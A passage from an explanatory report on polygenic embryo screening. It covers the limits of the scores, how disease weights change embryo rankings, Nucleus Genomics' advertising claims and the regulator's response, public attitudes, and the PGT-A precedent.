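The best way to find out how much this matters in practice would be to send the same embryos' data to several companies and compare the rankings. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would be cheap, because it requires no new biopsies and no waiting for children to grow up. It would also be awkward for the companies, because customers would see where their rankings disagree.

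### What every score leaves out

Errors in reading the embryo's DNA are a smaller problem. Herasight reported that these errors shift each score by about 0.16 standard deviations in genomes rebuilt from PGT-A data. Errors of that size would reverse the order of fewer than one in ten pairs of embryos.

A larger gap comes from what the scores omit. Capalbo and colleagues note that they usually ignore rare variants, repeated stretches of DNA and large rearrangements, and capture only part of the influence of common variants. They also leave out environment and chance. An adult's doctor can correct for some of this by measuring blood pressure and cholesterol. According to *Polygenic risk scores for cardiovascular disease*, a 2026 review, adding a polygenic score to such a clinical model typically raises its AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. Doctors can't take these measurements from an embryo, so its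 score has to be used without them.

The scores may also become outdated, and researchers can't measure that uncertainty today. For example, variants associated with smoking have a major effect on the lifespans of today's older adults, so they appear in association studies of lifespan. Capalbo and colleagues expect these variants to matter less in future. If few people born in the 2020s smoke, a longevity score would rank embryos with these variants lower because of a risk they are unlikely to face. Better data on today's older adults would make the variants' weights in the score more precise, but wouldn't correct them for the change in smoking.

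### One number for a dozen diseases

When a couple screens for many diseases, the embryos' order also depends on how much weight each disease gets. The more diseases they screen for, the less likely it is that one embryo will have the lowest risk for all of them, and sometimes every embryo has a high risk for at least one. A combined health index, such as the one from Genomic Prediction described earlier, produces a single ranking by weighting each disease by the years of life typically lost to it.

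The weights in such an index are partly value judgments. Treff and colleagues acknowledge that their 2020 version counted only years of lost life, so a disease that disables people for decades without killing them had little weight. Other indexes use disability-adjusted life years, which include years lived in poor health, multiplied by a severity factor between 0 and 1. Adding up the losses from each disease also overstates the total. Someone who dies of a heart attack at 60 can't lose years to Alzheimer's at 80, but the sum counts both.

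Common diseases, especially heart disease, dominate these indexes. In *Embryo selection and economic discounting*, Metacelsus (2026), a prospective parent choosing among embryos, questions whether heart disease should count for so much. A boy born in 2027 with a high risk probably won't have heart trouble until middle age, and by 2072 treatment may be very different. Statins and blood-pressure drugs already work well, and the newer GLP-1 drugs have made type 2 diabetes less of a threat. Metacelsus therefore wants the weights to allow for medical progress. But heart disease has been the leading cause of death in the United States since at least 1950, despite decades of better medicine, which supports a more cautious view of how much progress to expect.

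An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weight given to each disease. Embryo A has a 25% lifetime risk of heart disease and a 1.5% risk of schizophrenia. Embryo B's risks are 30% and 0.5%. Suppose heart disease starts at 60 and takes away 8 healthy years, and schizophrenia starts at 22 and takes away 20. Embryo A's expected loss is 0.25 × 8 + 0.015 × 20 = 2.30 years, and embryo B's is 2.50, so A ranks first. The table's other rows change only the weights.

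| Weights | Years lost per case: heart disease | Years lost per case: schizophrenia | Expected loss, embryo A | Expected loss, embryo B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's medicine | 8 | 20 | 2.30 | 2.50 | A |
| Treatment halves the harm of heart disease | 4 | 20 | 1.30 | 1.30 | Tie |
| Treatment removes three-quarters of it | 2 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | B |
| Today's medicine, discounted by 3% a year | 1.4 | 10.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | B |

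The last row uses economic discounting, which gives less weight to harms further in the future. At 3% a year, a healthy year lost at 60 counts for 17% of one lost at birth, and a year lost at 22 counts for 52%. For simplicity, the table counts all of a disease's harm at the age when the disease starts. The order of the two embryos flips at a discount rate of about 1.8%, so their ranking depends on the choice of rate as well as on their DNA.

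A single discount rate combines two different reasons to discount. One is that treatments will improve, which is a prediction about each disease and could be quite wrong for some. The other is a preference for good things sooner. Parents may reasonably apply that preference to their own money, but it is harder to justify for their child's heart attack at 60, which will be just as bad for the child whenever the parents made their choice. A company that builds in a discount rate should at least let parents set it to zero.

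The risk estimates are as uncertain as the weights. Embryo A stays ahead in the first row only if the true gap in heart-disease risk is more than 2.5 percentage points. The eight scores tested in Mexico gave gaps of 0.9 to 4.6 points for a similar pair of embryos.

Parents can first remove any embryo that does worse than another on every trait, which requires no weights. A commenter on *the practical guide to superbabies*, an April 2026 guide on the forum LessWrong, suggests this step and says that parents otherwise use cut-offs or weighted spreadsheets. It works well for two or three traits, but with 12 unrelated diseases, the chance that one given embryo is worse than another on all of them is 1 in 4,096. The chance is somewhat higher when the diseases are related. Metacelsus found, for example, that embryos with a high risk of schizophrenia also tended to have a high risk of bipolar disorder.

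### When the honest answer is a tie

If companies ranked one embryo above another only when they were 95% sure it would have the higher trait value, they would almost never do so. With a score that explains 16% of the variance in the trait, the two embryos' scores would have to be 3.8 standard deviations apart, which happens in about one sibling pair in 6,000. The best and worst of five embryos typically score only 1.6 standard deviations apart, and at that gap the higher-scored one has the higher trait value about 76% of the time.

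Defenders of ranking reasonably reply to this standard that if two embryos are alike in every other way, parents lose nothing by transferring the one with the better score. Uncertainty doesn't turn a small expected gain into zero. Calling the scores tied matters when the embryos differ in something else, such as appearance, which embryologists use to judge the chance of a birth. Parents who see a strict ranking may then pass over the embryo most likely to implant in favor of one that another company would score lower.

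It also matters when parents consider setting an embryo aside altogether. Ding and colleagues suggest comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an embryo's true genetic risk is above some cut-off. If wrongly rejecting a low-risk embryo and wrongly keeping a high-risk one are equally bad, the couple should treat it as high risk. If wrongly rejecting it is three times as bad, as it might be for a couple with only two embryos, they should do so only when the chance exceeds 75%, and here they should keep it. (The general formula in the paper's methods section has the two costs the wrong way round, but its worked example is correct.)

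A simple form of grouping already exists. In 24 consecutive cases at Genomic Prediction, Treff and colleagues classed only ten of 114 chromosomally normal embryos as high risk for any disease, which left most couples with several "normal" embryos and no order among them. The weakness of this scheme is its single cut-off, since an embryo just above it hardly differs from one just below. *Impact of individual level uncertainty of lung cancer polygenic risk score* used a better scheme, which classed people as certainly high or certainly low only if their whole interval lay beyond the relevant cut-off, and as uncertain if their interval crossed it.

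A company could compare each embryo with the family's top-scored embryo. The example below uses the same IQ score as before and puts an embryo in the first group if the top embryo has less than a 65% chance of turning out better than it.

| Embryo | Score, in standard deviations from the family average | Expected IQ difference from A | Chance that A has the higher IQ | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
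| A | +0.9 | | | First |
| B | +0.6 | 1.8 points | 55% | First |
| C | +0.1 | 4.8 points | 64% | First |
| D | −0.5 | 8.4 points | 73% | Second |
| E | −1.1 | 12.0 points | 81% | Second |

The doctor would then choose among A, B and C by their chance of leading to a birth. A random pick from this group gives up 2.2 IQ points on average compared with taking A. Some parents will want those points, so the report should still show the scores. The 65% cutoff is also a choice, and a company should state it. Embryos C and D are closer together than A and C, so they would count as tied if compared directly, even though the cutoff separates them. Any set of groups has an arbitrary edge like this, so each embryo's distance from the top is more informative than its group.

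A health index needs the same treatment, but the company would also vary the weight given to each disease. It would recompute the order many times, with different disease weights and different plausible sets of genetic weights, and report how often each embryo came first. An embryo that leads in 90% of the runs has a secure place. If two embryos lead in 45% and 40% of the runs, they are practically tied, and parents can choose between them by deciding which diseases they fear most. These runs take little computing. Ding and colleagues needed about 2 gigabytes to store 500 sets of weights for one trait, and less than five minutes to apply them to 10,000 people.

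## What are buyers told, and what do they understand?

Most prospective parents first hear of polygenic embryo screening from an advertisement, a press release or a news story. In these, companies tend to give one large number without saying what it compares. Several of the numbers are defensible once the reader knows the comparison. Surveys show that many Americans are interested in screening, but they provide much less evidence about whether customers understand the results.

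### "Have your best baby"

In late 2025 Nucleus Genomics put up signs in New York subway stations that read "Have your best baby". The campaign also included the claim that "height is 80 per cent genetic". Critics accused the company of a "misuse of science" in a newspaper report that the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, reproduced.

The height claim is roughly right about heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from their genes. But it is a poor guide to what a customer can buy, because today's scores capture only about half of the genetic influence on height. Choosing the top-scored of five embryos would add about 3.2 cm on average with the best current scores, and about 4.5 cm with a score that captured all of the genetic influence.

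The claim "best" is harder to check. Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, told Coast FM that it means using science to reduce disease risk and, for interested parents, predicting traits such as height. The company's app also shows intelligence and eye colour, so which embryo is "best" depends on how much the parents value each trait.

The bioethicists Arthur Caplan and James Tabery called another Nucleus phrase, "genetic optimization", tone-deaf marketing that tramples over legitimate science in Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. The phrase suggests that Nucleus improves an embryo, but its software only compares the embryos a couple already has.

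Subway signs also reach people who have no fertility problem. *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025), a blog post, describes the campaign as advertising for elective IVF, meaning IVF without a medical need. Nucleus made this offer more explicit in August 2026, when it announced a partnership with Legacy, a sperm-testing company, to help couples decide whether IVF is right for them. In the announcement, reposted on Simplify's company profile *Nucleus Genomics*, Sadeghi said the decision usually comes down to egg quality, sperm quality and genetics.

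A fertile couple could therefore take a cheek-swab test at home, learn that they have a raised risk of some common disease, and start IVF because of it. The announcement doesn't mention the risks of IVF, and for these couples that omission matters more than any exaggeration about height.

### Halving the risk of disease

In October 2025 Nucleus Genomics told couples with five embryos to expect a "greater than 50% risk reduction" in common diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers. The study that its founder co-wrote that month gave a range of 27–67% across nine diseases, so the claim holds for only some of them. These figures apply only to couples of European ancestry, and they are relative reductions, which mean little without the starting risk.

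The release also names several diseases together, which could lead readers to expect the full reduction in each. A couple usually can't get all of them, because the embryo with the lowest risk of diabetes is rarely the one with the lowest risk of Alzheimer's. In the earlier example, a disease affects 5% of people and the score explains 10% of liability. Choosing among five embryos for that disease alone lowers the risk from 5% to 2.7%, a relative reduction of 47%. If the couple gives equal weight to three unrelated diseases of this kind, the risk of each falls only to about 3.6%, a relative reduction of 29%.

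Screening for all three diseases still prevents more illness overall, because the reductions add up to about 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for one disease alone. Nucleus could have made an honest case for screening on that basis while advertising a smaller number for each disease.

### Fourteen IQ points

In September 2026 Nucleus presented a set of models called Vitruvian. "AI is rapidly getting smarter," Sadeghi wrote on X. "Now, humanity can too." The company said the models could optimise embryos for 14 IQ points, almost one standard deviation.

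Radar Digital's own technical document gives 14.3 points as the expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is about 7.2 points. With five embryos, the expected difference between highest and lowest falls to 10.8 points, and the gain over an average embryo falls to 5.4.

Komando put the real gain at "closer to 5 points," against the 14-point headline, and an article on Simplify's page did the same. The gap comes mostly from the number of embryos rather than a dispute with the company. The 5-point figure assumes a batch of five, while the 14-point headline needs ten, which many couples will never have.

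The figures depend on how well the model predicts. Nucleus tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank and reported that it explained about 19% of the cognitive variation. Herasight's corrected correlation implies 20%, so the two companies now claim similar accuracy for IQ. The table's first two columns of figures come from Nucleus's document. The last two show what 19% implies for individual embryos if siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5.

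| Embryos | Highest-scored minus lowest-scored | Highest-scored minus average | Chance that the highest-scored embryo has the highest IQ | Chance that the lowest-scored embryo has a higher IQ than the highest-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8 points | 5.4 points | 38% | 22% |
| 10 | 14.3 points | 7.2 points | 26% | 15% |

A random pick would find the embryo with the highest IQ 20% of the time with five embryos and 10% of the time with ten, so the model does much better than chance. It would still miss that embryo in about three out of four batches of ten. As the batch gets larger, the advertised number grows, but the chance of picking the embryo with the highest IQ shrinks.

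### The advertising decision

The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, reviewed Nucleus Genomics' claims for its Nucleus IVF+ service. In a decision published on 11 September 2026, it recommended that the company change or drop several of them. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports the finding that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it predicts disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour.

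The division concluded that the company's evidence did not show it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. The table above supports that conclusion even if every figure in Nucleus's document is correct. The division also questioned advertisements suggesting that the company could reliably predict hair colour and individual differences in the risk of certain diseases.

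Nucleus could reply that parents benefit if they do better than a random choice, even if they don't find the best embryo. An average gain of 5 to 7 points would be a real benefit if the model is right. This is a reasonable defence of the product, but a weaker defence of advertisements that would lead a reader to conclude that the company can tell which child will be cleverest.

Scores predict eye colour far better than IQ, because variants in one small region of the genome account for most of the difference between blue and brown eyes. They are less accurate for green and hazel eyes. A company can still overstate the accuracy of its eye colour predictions.

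The division can't fine a company or take down its advertisements, so compliance is voluntary. Nucleus disagreed with the conclusions and announced an appeal, which goes to a separate panel, the National Advertising Review Board. No result of the appeal appears to be public as of early December 2026. The 14-point post was still circulating on X more than two weeks after the decision.

### Herasight, Orchid and the quarrel over validation

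Other sellers make different promises. Orchid states that its embryo report covers only health conditions, not traits such as IQ or height. This avoids the claims that are hardest to defend, but it doesn't make the disease predictions more accurate.

Herasight sells both kinds of prediction. When it launched in 2025, Astral Codex Ten estimated the gain from its IQ predictor at 6 to 9 points. Herasight's researchers report a correlation of about 0.45 for the predictor. With that correlation, the formula used earlier gives a gain of 6 points for a couple with six embryos, and a gain of 9 points would take about 20 embryos. Few couples have 20 transferable embryos, so most buyers should expect about 6 points or less. Heliospect Genomics reportedly pitched IQ screening too, and it now refers enquiries about embryos to Herasight.

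When Herasight launched, it attacked its competitors for a lack of scientific rigour. It was harshest about Nucleus, whose predictions it called misleading and unreliable. Herasight had a commercial motive, but its criticism had merit. Nucleus was already selling predictions of IQ, height and many other outcomes from embryo data, and Nucleus's large sibling test of disease scores came only months later, in October 2025.

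Since then Herasight has published more about how its scores perform across ancestry groups, while Nucleus has released the weights of its Origin disease models. A buyer can't settle the dispute by asking which company is more transparent, because that depends on what kind of information the buyer wants.

The dispute also goes out of date quickly. Nucleus updated its height, body mass index and IQ scores in September 2026, so a couple who bought a report a year earlier chose an embryo using a model the company has since replaced. If the new model would have ranked a different embryo first, they may already have a child chosen using the old model.

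### What released weights let outsiders check

Nucleus said that releasing the weights made its science "completely transparent". The release allows some important checks. A geneticist with access to a research database can use the weights to score its volunteers and see whether people with higher scores get diabetes more often. They can also repeat the test between siblings, measure how far accuracy falls in African or East Asian groups, and compare the results with those of free scores from a public catalogue.

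The weights don't show everything that matters to a buyer. If the volunteers in a test also helped to set the weights, the score will look better than it is, so outsiders need to know exactly which people the company used. The weights also leave out the steps that turn a score into a figure such as "18% lifetime risk", including the starting risk and the adjustment for ancestry. They don't show how accurately the laboratory read a particular embryo's DNA, or whether the app uses the version the company released.

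Origin also covers only age-related diseases such as heart disease and cancer. Nucleus's IQ claim of 14.3 points comes from Vitruvian, a separate and later set of models, so checking Origin cannot verify that figure.

### What surveys show about interest and worry

Companies often cite public support. Nucleus Genomics said in *Beverly Hills Fertility Becomes First Clinic to join Nucleus IVF+ Network* (2025) that nearly three-quarters of American adults support advanced genetic screening during IVF, including for Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer and colleagues, 2024), a survey of about 1,400 American adults, similarly found that about three-quarters approved of screening for physical or psychiatric illness.

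Only about a third approved of using screening to predict traits unrelated to disease. Nucleus was promoting a product that predicts both diseases and other traits, so the three-quarters figure supports only part of it. More than half of respondents worried that screening would create false expectations about the child or encourage eugenic practices. The researchers showed a smaller group the list of possible problems before asking for an opinion. A smaller share of that group approved, and a larger share were unsure. Many people's support therefore seems to be a first impression that they revise when they hear about the drawbacks.

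Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked about 6,800 Americans what they would do to improve a child's chance of attending a top-100 college. They told people to imagine that they were already having IVF and that the genetic services were free and safe. 38% said they would probably use polygenic screening, compared with 28% for gene editing and 68% for a college entrance exam prep course. Interest would presumably be lower if people had to pay Nucleus's prices or start IVF first.

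People's answers also change when they have to choose between embryos. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, describes an experiment with 1,467 Americans, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. When asked in general terms, participants favoured screening for disease over screening for traits such as intelligence, though 61% were willing to screen for non-medical traits. When they had to pick between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

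If real patients behave the same way, general questions about approval will underestimate how much an IQ score affects their decision once they see it. Parents who meant to use only the disease results may find the rest hard to ignore. A company can prevent this by reporting only health conditions, but not by showing everything and telling parents to disregard what they dislike.

The few studies of healthcare professionals suggest they are more cautious. A Startup Fortune news article reposted on Simplify cites recent scoping reviews, which map all the research on a question. In that research, healthcare professionals argued for limiting screening to medical conditions, and disapproval among the American public was most closely associated with fear of eugenics. The article also reports that many IVF clinics decline to offer the tests because they worry about creating expectations no embryo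 can meet. Clinicians may be cautious because they have the most contact with disappointed patients, but they also have little experience with this test.

### How people read a risk

All these surveys measure willingness. Someone can want a test and misread its result, and polygenic reports give them several ways to do so.

A parent could easily mistake a percentile for the chance of disease. In the earlier breast cancer example, an embryo at the 84th percentile of scores had a lifetime risk of 17.9%, not 84%. Even a parent who knows what a percentile is may not guess that the embryo at the 16th percentile still has a 7.9% risk.

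Relative risks cause a better-documented mistake. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) describes a 1995 British warning that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and there were an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The warning was accurate, but women made serious reproductive decisions because they had only the relative figure. Embryo screening companies use the same kind of figure to describe a benefit, so buyers are likely to overvalue the test.

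Sellers can also present a trait as a disease by choosing a cut-off. Nucleus's gain of 5.4 IQ points from five embryos sounds moderate. For an average couple, the same gain lowers the chance of an IQ below 70 from about 2.3% to 0.8%, which a company could advertise as a two-thirds reduction in the risk of intellectual disability. The true reduction would be smaller, because many cases of severe disability come from new mutations or chromosomal abnormalities that a polygenic score misses. Participants in the two-embryo experiment saw intelligence described as a risk of low IQ, which may partly explain why they treated it like heart disease.

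### The companies' reply

The companies answer that patients want this information and can use it. When Nucleus Genomics (2025) launched its embryo software, it said the software would let parents "see and understand a complete genetic profile". Sadeghi argued that an embryo's DNA file reveals more about a baby's future than any other test a doctor could run at that stage. He is right about middle age, since no other test available then predicts heart disease at 60. But the older chromosome test is far more informative about whether there will be a baby at all.

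Sellers have a good argument for giving couples these risk estimates. IVF patients already make decisions on uncertain evidence, such as how many embryos to transfer or whether to go through another cycle, and doctors tell them the success rates even though some patients might misunderstand them. Couples who carry the variant for a single-gene disorder routinely discuss probabilities with a genetic counsellor, a health professional trained to explain inherited risk. On this view, a couple who can weigh a one-in-four risk of cystic fibrosis can learn to compare a 12% risk of breast cancer with an 8% one, and withholding the numbers to protect them from confusion would mean making the decision for them.

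Counselling would help, but it would have to cover much more than it does for a single-gene disorder. A couple with five embryos and Herasight's 17 disease scores receives 85 risk estimates. In an hour-long session, the counsellor would have about 42 seconds for each, with no time left for height, IQ or how to weigh one disease against another. Most couples would have to rely on a summary whose contents the company chooses.

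A counsellor can explain only what the company has measured and disclosed. If the laboratory hasn't tested a score in families like the couple's, the counsellor can't tell them how accurate it is for them. Marketing makes the conversation harder. In its August 2026 announcement, Nucleus said its embryo analysis was becoming "a new standard of care in IVF". Doctors use "standard of care" to mean what competent practitioners normally do, but the American Society for Reproductive Medicine says clinics shouldn't offer the test to patients yet.

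Polyakov doubts that explanation can solve the problem. He regards the choices as impossible value judgements, and expects some parents to second-guess themselves for years or to transfer none of their embryos. In the first published case, the couple postponed transferring their three remaining embryos and went through another IVF cycle. This is only one couple, and they may have been glad to have the information. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that companies such as Herasight push parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

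The companies could test their side of this argument at little cost, but none appears to have done so. After a counselling session, they could ask each customer how likely the top-ranked embryo is to have the highest IQ of the batch, or how many couples like them would have to screen to prevent one case of diabetes. Both questions have approximate answers, so the companies could publish how many customers came close.

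## Is a weak prediction better than none when the choice is final?

The best argument for using a weak polygenic score is that a couple with five normal embryos has to choose one anyway. Without a score, the choice is random with respect to later disease, so a score that predicts differences between siblings even slightly better than chance improves the expected result. Suppose a score explains only 1% of the variance in liability to a disease that affects 5% of people. Transferring the lowest-scoring of five embryos would lower the risk from 5% to 4.2%, preventing about one case for every 120 couples. A better score would prevent more cases, but on this argument the weak one is still worth using.

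Astral Codex Ten, whose author declares a conflict of interest, puts the argument in dollars. Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 for five embryos and claimed to cut the absolute risk of type 2 diabetes by 12 percentage points. Preventing one case therefore cost about $27,000, which many people with diabetes would gladly have paid. With the 6.8-point reduction calculated earlier for a disease that affects 20% of people, the cost is about $48,000, still a bargain. The bargain looks worse if the parents would otherwise have invested the money for the child, because $48,000 growing at 7% a year above inflation becomes about $1 million in 45 years. But few parents would do that, and the same fee also buys scores for other diseases.

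The philosopher Julian Savulescu made a moral version of the argument in 2001, long before companies could score embryos. His principle of procreative beneficence holds that, of the children a couple could have, they should select the one whose life they expect to go best, or at least as well as any other's, based on the relevant information they have. In one of his cases, a couple has two embryos that differ in their test results only because one has a predisposition to asthma. He argues that the couple should transfer the other, since they have a reason to avoid the embryo with the predisposition and no reason to prefer it. By "should" he means that they have good reason to, and that other people may try to persuade them but not force them. He applies the principle to intelligence as well as disease, and would allow such selection even if it increased social inequality. More recently, Soni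 and Savulescu, writing for the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, urged regulators to make screening available to people who can't pay for it.

*Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (Cohn, Barlevy and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2026) reviews 54 papers and finds that they often cite Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence in support of screening. In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics* (2007), Sparrow objects that Savulescu slides from the modest claim that parents have some reason to want the best for their children to the claim that they have a duty to produce the best child possible. The argument that a weak prediction is better than none because parents must choose an embryo anyway needs only the modest claim. Sparrow's other objection, that Savulescu has no workable account of the best life, is harder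 to set aside because it applies whenever one embryo has a lower risk of heart disease and another has a higher predicted IQ.

### When the argument works

The argument that a weak prediction is better than none depends on four conditions. The score predicts differences between siblings in the right direction, and selecting on it doesn't make other outcomes worse. The couple uses it only to break ties between otherwise equal embryos. Testing costs them little. They don't discard embryos or go through extra egg retrievals because of the result.

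Sibling tests suggest that most scores for common diseases point in the right direction, at least for couples of European ancestry. Direction is all that matters when a couple uses a score only to choose between otherwise equal embryos. If a company promises 7 IQ points and the real gain is 3, the couple has still gained 3. The exaggeration does harm when they give something up for the score, because they may give up more than they would have for 3 points.

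Selecting an embryo for a low risk of one disease can also raise its risk of another, even when the score is accurate, because many variants affect several traits. Lencz and colleagues simulated couples who select against one disease when a second has a negative genetic correlation with it, meaning that variants protecting against one tend to promote the other. Such correlations are uncommon, and typical ones are about −0.1. With five embryos, a correlation of −0.1 raised the risk of the second disease by about 6% in relative terms. If each disease affects 5% of people, selection lowers the first risk to 2.7% and raises the second to 5.3%. The most negative correlation the researchers found in a public database was −0.3, between ulcerative colitis and chronic kidney disease. A correlation that strong would raise the second risk to 5.8%, and the couple would still benefit overall unless the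 second disease were about three times as bad as the first.

Astral Codex Ten reproduces tables of genetic correlations in which nearly all are zero or positive, so selecting against one disease usually lowers the risk of others or leaves it unchanged. One exception is anorexia, which is linked to variants that are also linked to higher IQ. The newsletter asks whether parents whose daughter got into Harvard would worry that she was slightly more likely to become anorexic. This is a fair response to concerns about risks that researchers have measured and parents know about. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* cites a 2022 study linking higher IQ causally to Parkinson's disease. The link may be small, but parents who select for IQ can't weigh it if the company's report leaves it out.

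A polygenic score is no longer just a tie-breaker if it ranks a weaker embryo first. *The use of preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* (American Society for Reproductive Medicine, 2024) describes a study of chromosomally normal embryos in which about 69% of those that became blastocysts in five days implanted and kept developing, compared with 53% of those that took seven. That study was small, and the difference could have been due to chance, but a second study found a clear drop in live births with slower embryos.

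Suppose a couple has two embryos, one with a 65% chance of leading to a birth and one with a 45% chance, and the second has the lower disease score. If they are willing to transfer both in turn, their chance of at least one birth is 81% whichever goes first, but starting with the second embryo takes an average of 1.55 transfers instead of 1.35. If they can have only one transfer, following the score lowers their chance of a child by 20 percentage points. In return, the child's risk of a disease that affects 5% of people would be about 2.6 percentage points lower.

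Testing adds little risk for couples who are already having PGT-A, because their embryos are biopsied and frozen anyway. Other couples take on whatever risk the biopsy carries, and the evidence on that is mixed. One study in ASRM's review found pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, in 10.5% of pregnancies after a biopsy and 4.1% of the others, while another, of about 2,800 single births, found no difference. Couples with untested embryos in storage have to thaw, biopsy and refreeze them. In one study, 98.3% of embryos survived the first thaw and 87.5% the second, although the laboratory had first frozen some of them by an older, slower method. At those rates, a couple with five stored embryos would lose more than half an embryo on average by testing them.

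Couples are probably most likely to break the condition about discarding embryos and repeating retrievals. ASRM's ethics committee warns in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that parents may judge fewer embryos suitable, or go through several IVF cycles in search of a lower risk. If each embryo has a 65% chance of leading to a birth, a couple with three embryos has a 96% chance of at least one child. Ruling out one embryo lowers this to 88%, and ruling out two lowers it to 65%. Choosing the lowest-scoring of three embryos lowers the risk of the 5% disease by only 1.8 percentage points.

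Polyakov worries that some parents will transfer no embryos. Many of the papers that Cohn and colleagues reviewed raise the same concern under the name "choice overload". The evidence comes mostly from commentary and interviews, so nobody knows how common the problem is.

The argument is therefore strongest for couples who are already having IVF and PGT-A, have several normal embryos of similar quality, and keep all of them. It is weakest for fertile couples who start IVF to get the score, since they don't have to choose among embryos until they create some.

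### What is final, and what freezing preserves

Critics often object that embryo selection is irreversible, which can refer to several different problems. One is that once an embryo implants, parents can end the pregnancy but can't exchange it for one from another embryo. This is true of every transfer, whether or not the embryos were scored, so it isn't an argument against using a score as a tie-breaker.

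Discarding embryos is also final, but couples can avoid it by keeping the embryos they don't transfer frozen. They can then use them after a failed transfer or for a second child. The company can also rescore the embryos from stored data when a better model appears, without a new biopsy. Waiting for that model has little benefit, though. If a new score explained 15% of liability instead of 10%, choosing among five embryos would lower the risk of a disease from 5% to 2.2% instead of 2.7%. Freezing stops the embryos from ageing, but the mother still gets older, and pregnancy becomes riskier with age.

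Freezing can't solve the other two problems. Most of the diseases appear decades after the transfer, long after the parents have used or given up their remaining embryos. Parents also never see the child that another embryo would have become. A second child from the same batch gives them one comparison, which is far too little to judge a score.

### Why errors stay hidden

One case can't show whether a predicted risk was right, so a parent whose child develops diabetes at 50 learns almost nothing about the score. If the child stays healthy, the parent will probably credit the test, even if it was worthless.

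Companies that sell embryo screening learn little more from their own customers. They collect the fee within months, and they will probably replace their models many times before the first children reach middle age. To show by the usual statistical standards that screening had cut the risk of a disease from 5% to 2.7%, researchers would have to follow about 1,100 children chosen for their low predicted risk of that disease, and as many comparable unscreened children, into old age. Far fewer screened children exist so far, and their parents used different scores and selected against different combinations of diseases.

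Lencz and colleagues write that nobody could ethically or practically generate real outcome data for embryo selection. The practical obstacle is greater than the ethical one. Some couples would probably agree to let chance decide whether they received the best-scored embryo or a random one, but the results would not be available until after they had died.

Courts would also struggle to judge from one child's illness whether a screening company made a mistake. Suppose a child develops a disease that affects 5% of people, and the parents sue. Another embryo would very probably have become a child without the disease, but that is true whether the score was excellent, worthless or never bought, so it isn't evidence either way. The court would need evidence from hundreds of the company's other customers, whose children would also have to be old enough to fall ill.

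That leaves sibling tests in adults as the main protection, despite their blindness to changes between generations.

### The precedent of PGT-A

Clinics sold another embryo test, PGT-A, widely before anyone knew whether it helped patients. The early version examined only five to ten chromosomes, and all but one of its randomised trials failed to show a benefit. Laboratories then began testing all the chromosomes, and sales kept growing. The share of American IVF cycles with some form of genetic testing rose from 14% in 2014 to 44% in 2019.

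Early trials of the newer version looked good. In one pilot study of 112 women under 35, 69% of transfers after testing led to an ongoing pregnancy, compared with 42% without testing. But counting by transfer leaves out women who had no transfer because all their embryos tested abnormal. It also leaves out births lost when clinics discard embryos that could have become children.

Larger trials later counted every woman who took part. The STAR trial (2019) enrolled 661 women at 34 clinics. A trial by Yan, Qin and colleagues, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, enrolled 1,212 women at 14 Chinese centres. Each woman had at least three good embryos, and the trial counted births from up to three transfers within a year. The table also includes a trial of women aged 38 to 41 from ASRM's review.

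| Trial | What the researchers counted | With PGT-A | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, ages 25–40 | Ongoing pregnancies per transfer | 50% | 46% |
| STAR, ages 25–40 | Ongoing pregnancies per woman | 41.8% | 43.5% |
| Ages 38–41 | Births per transfer | 52.9% | 24.2% |
| Ages 38–41 | Births per cycle | 36% | 21.9% |
| Ages 38–41 | Births including frozen transfers in the next six months | 37% | 33.3% |
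| Yan and colleagues, ages 20–37 | Births per woman, up to three transfers | 77.2% | 81.8% |

The large advantage for older women nearly disappears once the untested group has had time to use its frozen embryos. In the Chinese trial, the birth rate was 4.6 percentage points lower in the tested group, with a 95% interval from 0 to 9.2. Testing may therefore have made no difference, or it may have left a substantial number of women without a child they would otherwise have had. It reduced miscarriages from 12.6% to 8.7% of clinical pregnancies, which matters to patients even if the number of births is the same.

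Clinics that discard every embryo labelled abnormal never find out which ones would have become healthy children, so discarding embryos also hid the test's mistakes. One team ran PGT-A on stored DNA from embryos that had become 76 healthy babies and found that 17.1% would have failed the test, though the DNA was two to three years old, which may have distorted some results. Another team followed 50 patients who chose to transfer embryos with abnormal results. The 141 embryos led to eight live births, but only one came from the 76 embryos that the laboratory had classed as fully aneuploid. EMJ's *First Healthy Twins Born After Aneuploid Embryo Transfer* reports another rare exception, twins born to a 42-year-old woman. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the diagnostic accuracy* (Bacal, Li and colleagues, 2025) described the rate of misdiagnosis in both directions as still unknown and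 set out to estimate it.

Most of the wrongly rejected embryos seem to be mosaic, meaning their biopsies appear to contain both normal and abnormal cells. Defenders of PGT-A stress that mosaic embryos differ from fully aneuploid ones, as BioNews' *PGT-A in young good prognosis populations* does in reply to the Chinese trial. Yan and colleagues classed 11.7% of the tested embryos as mosaic, and their protocol ruled out transferring them. Some of the missing births may therefore be due to this rule, which clinics can change.

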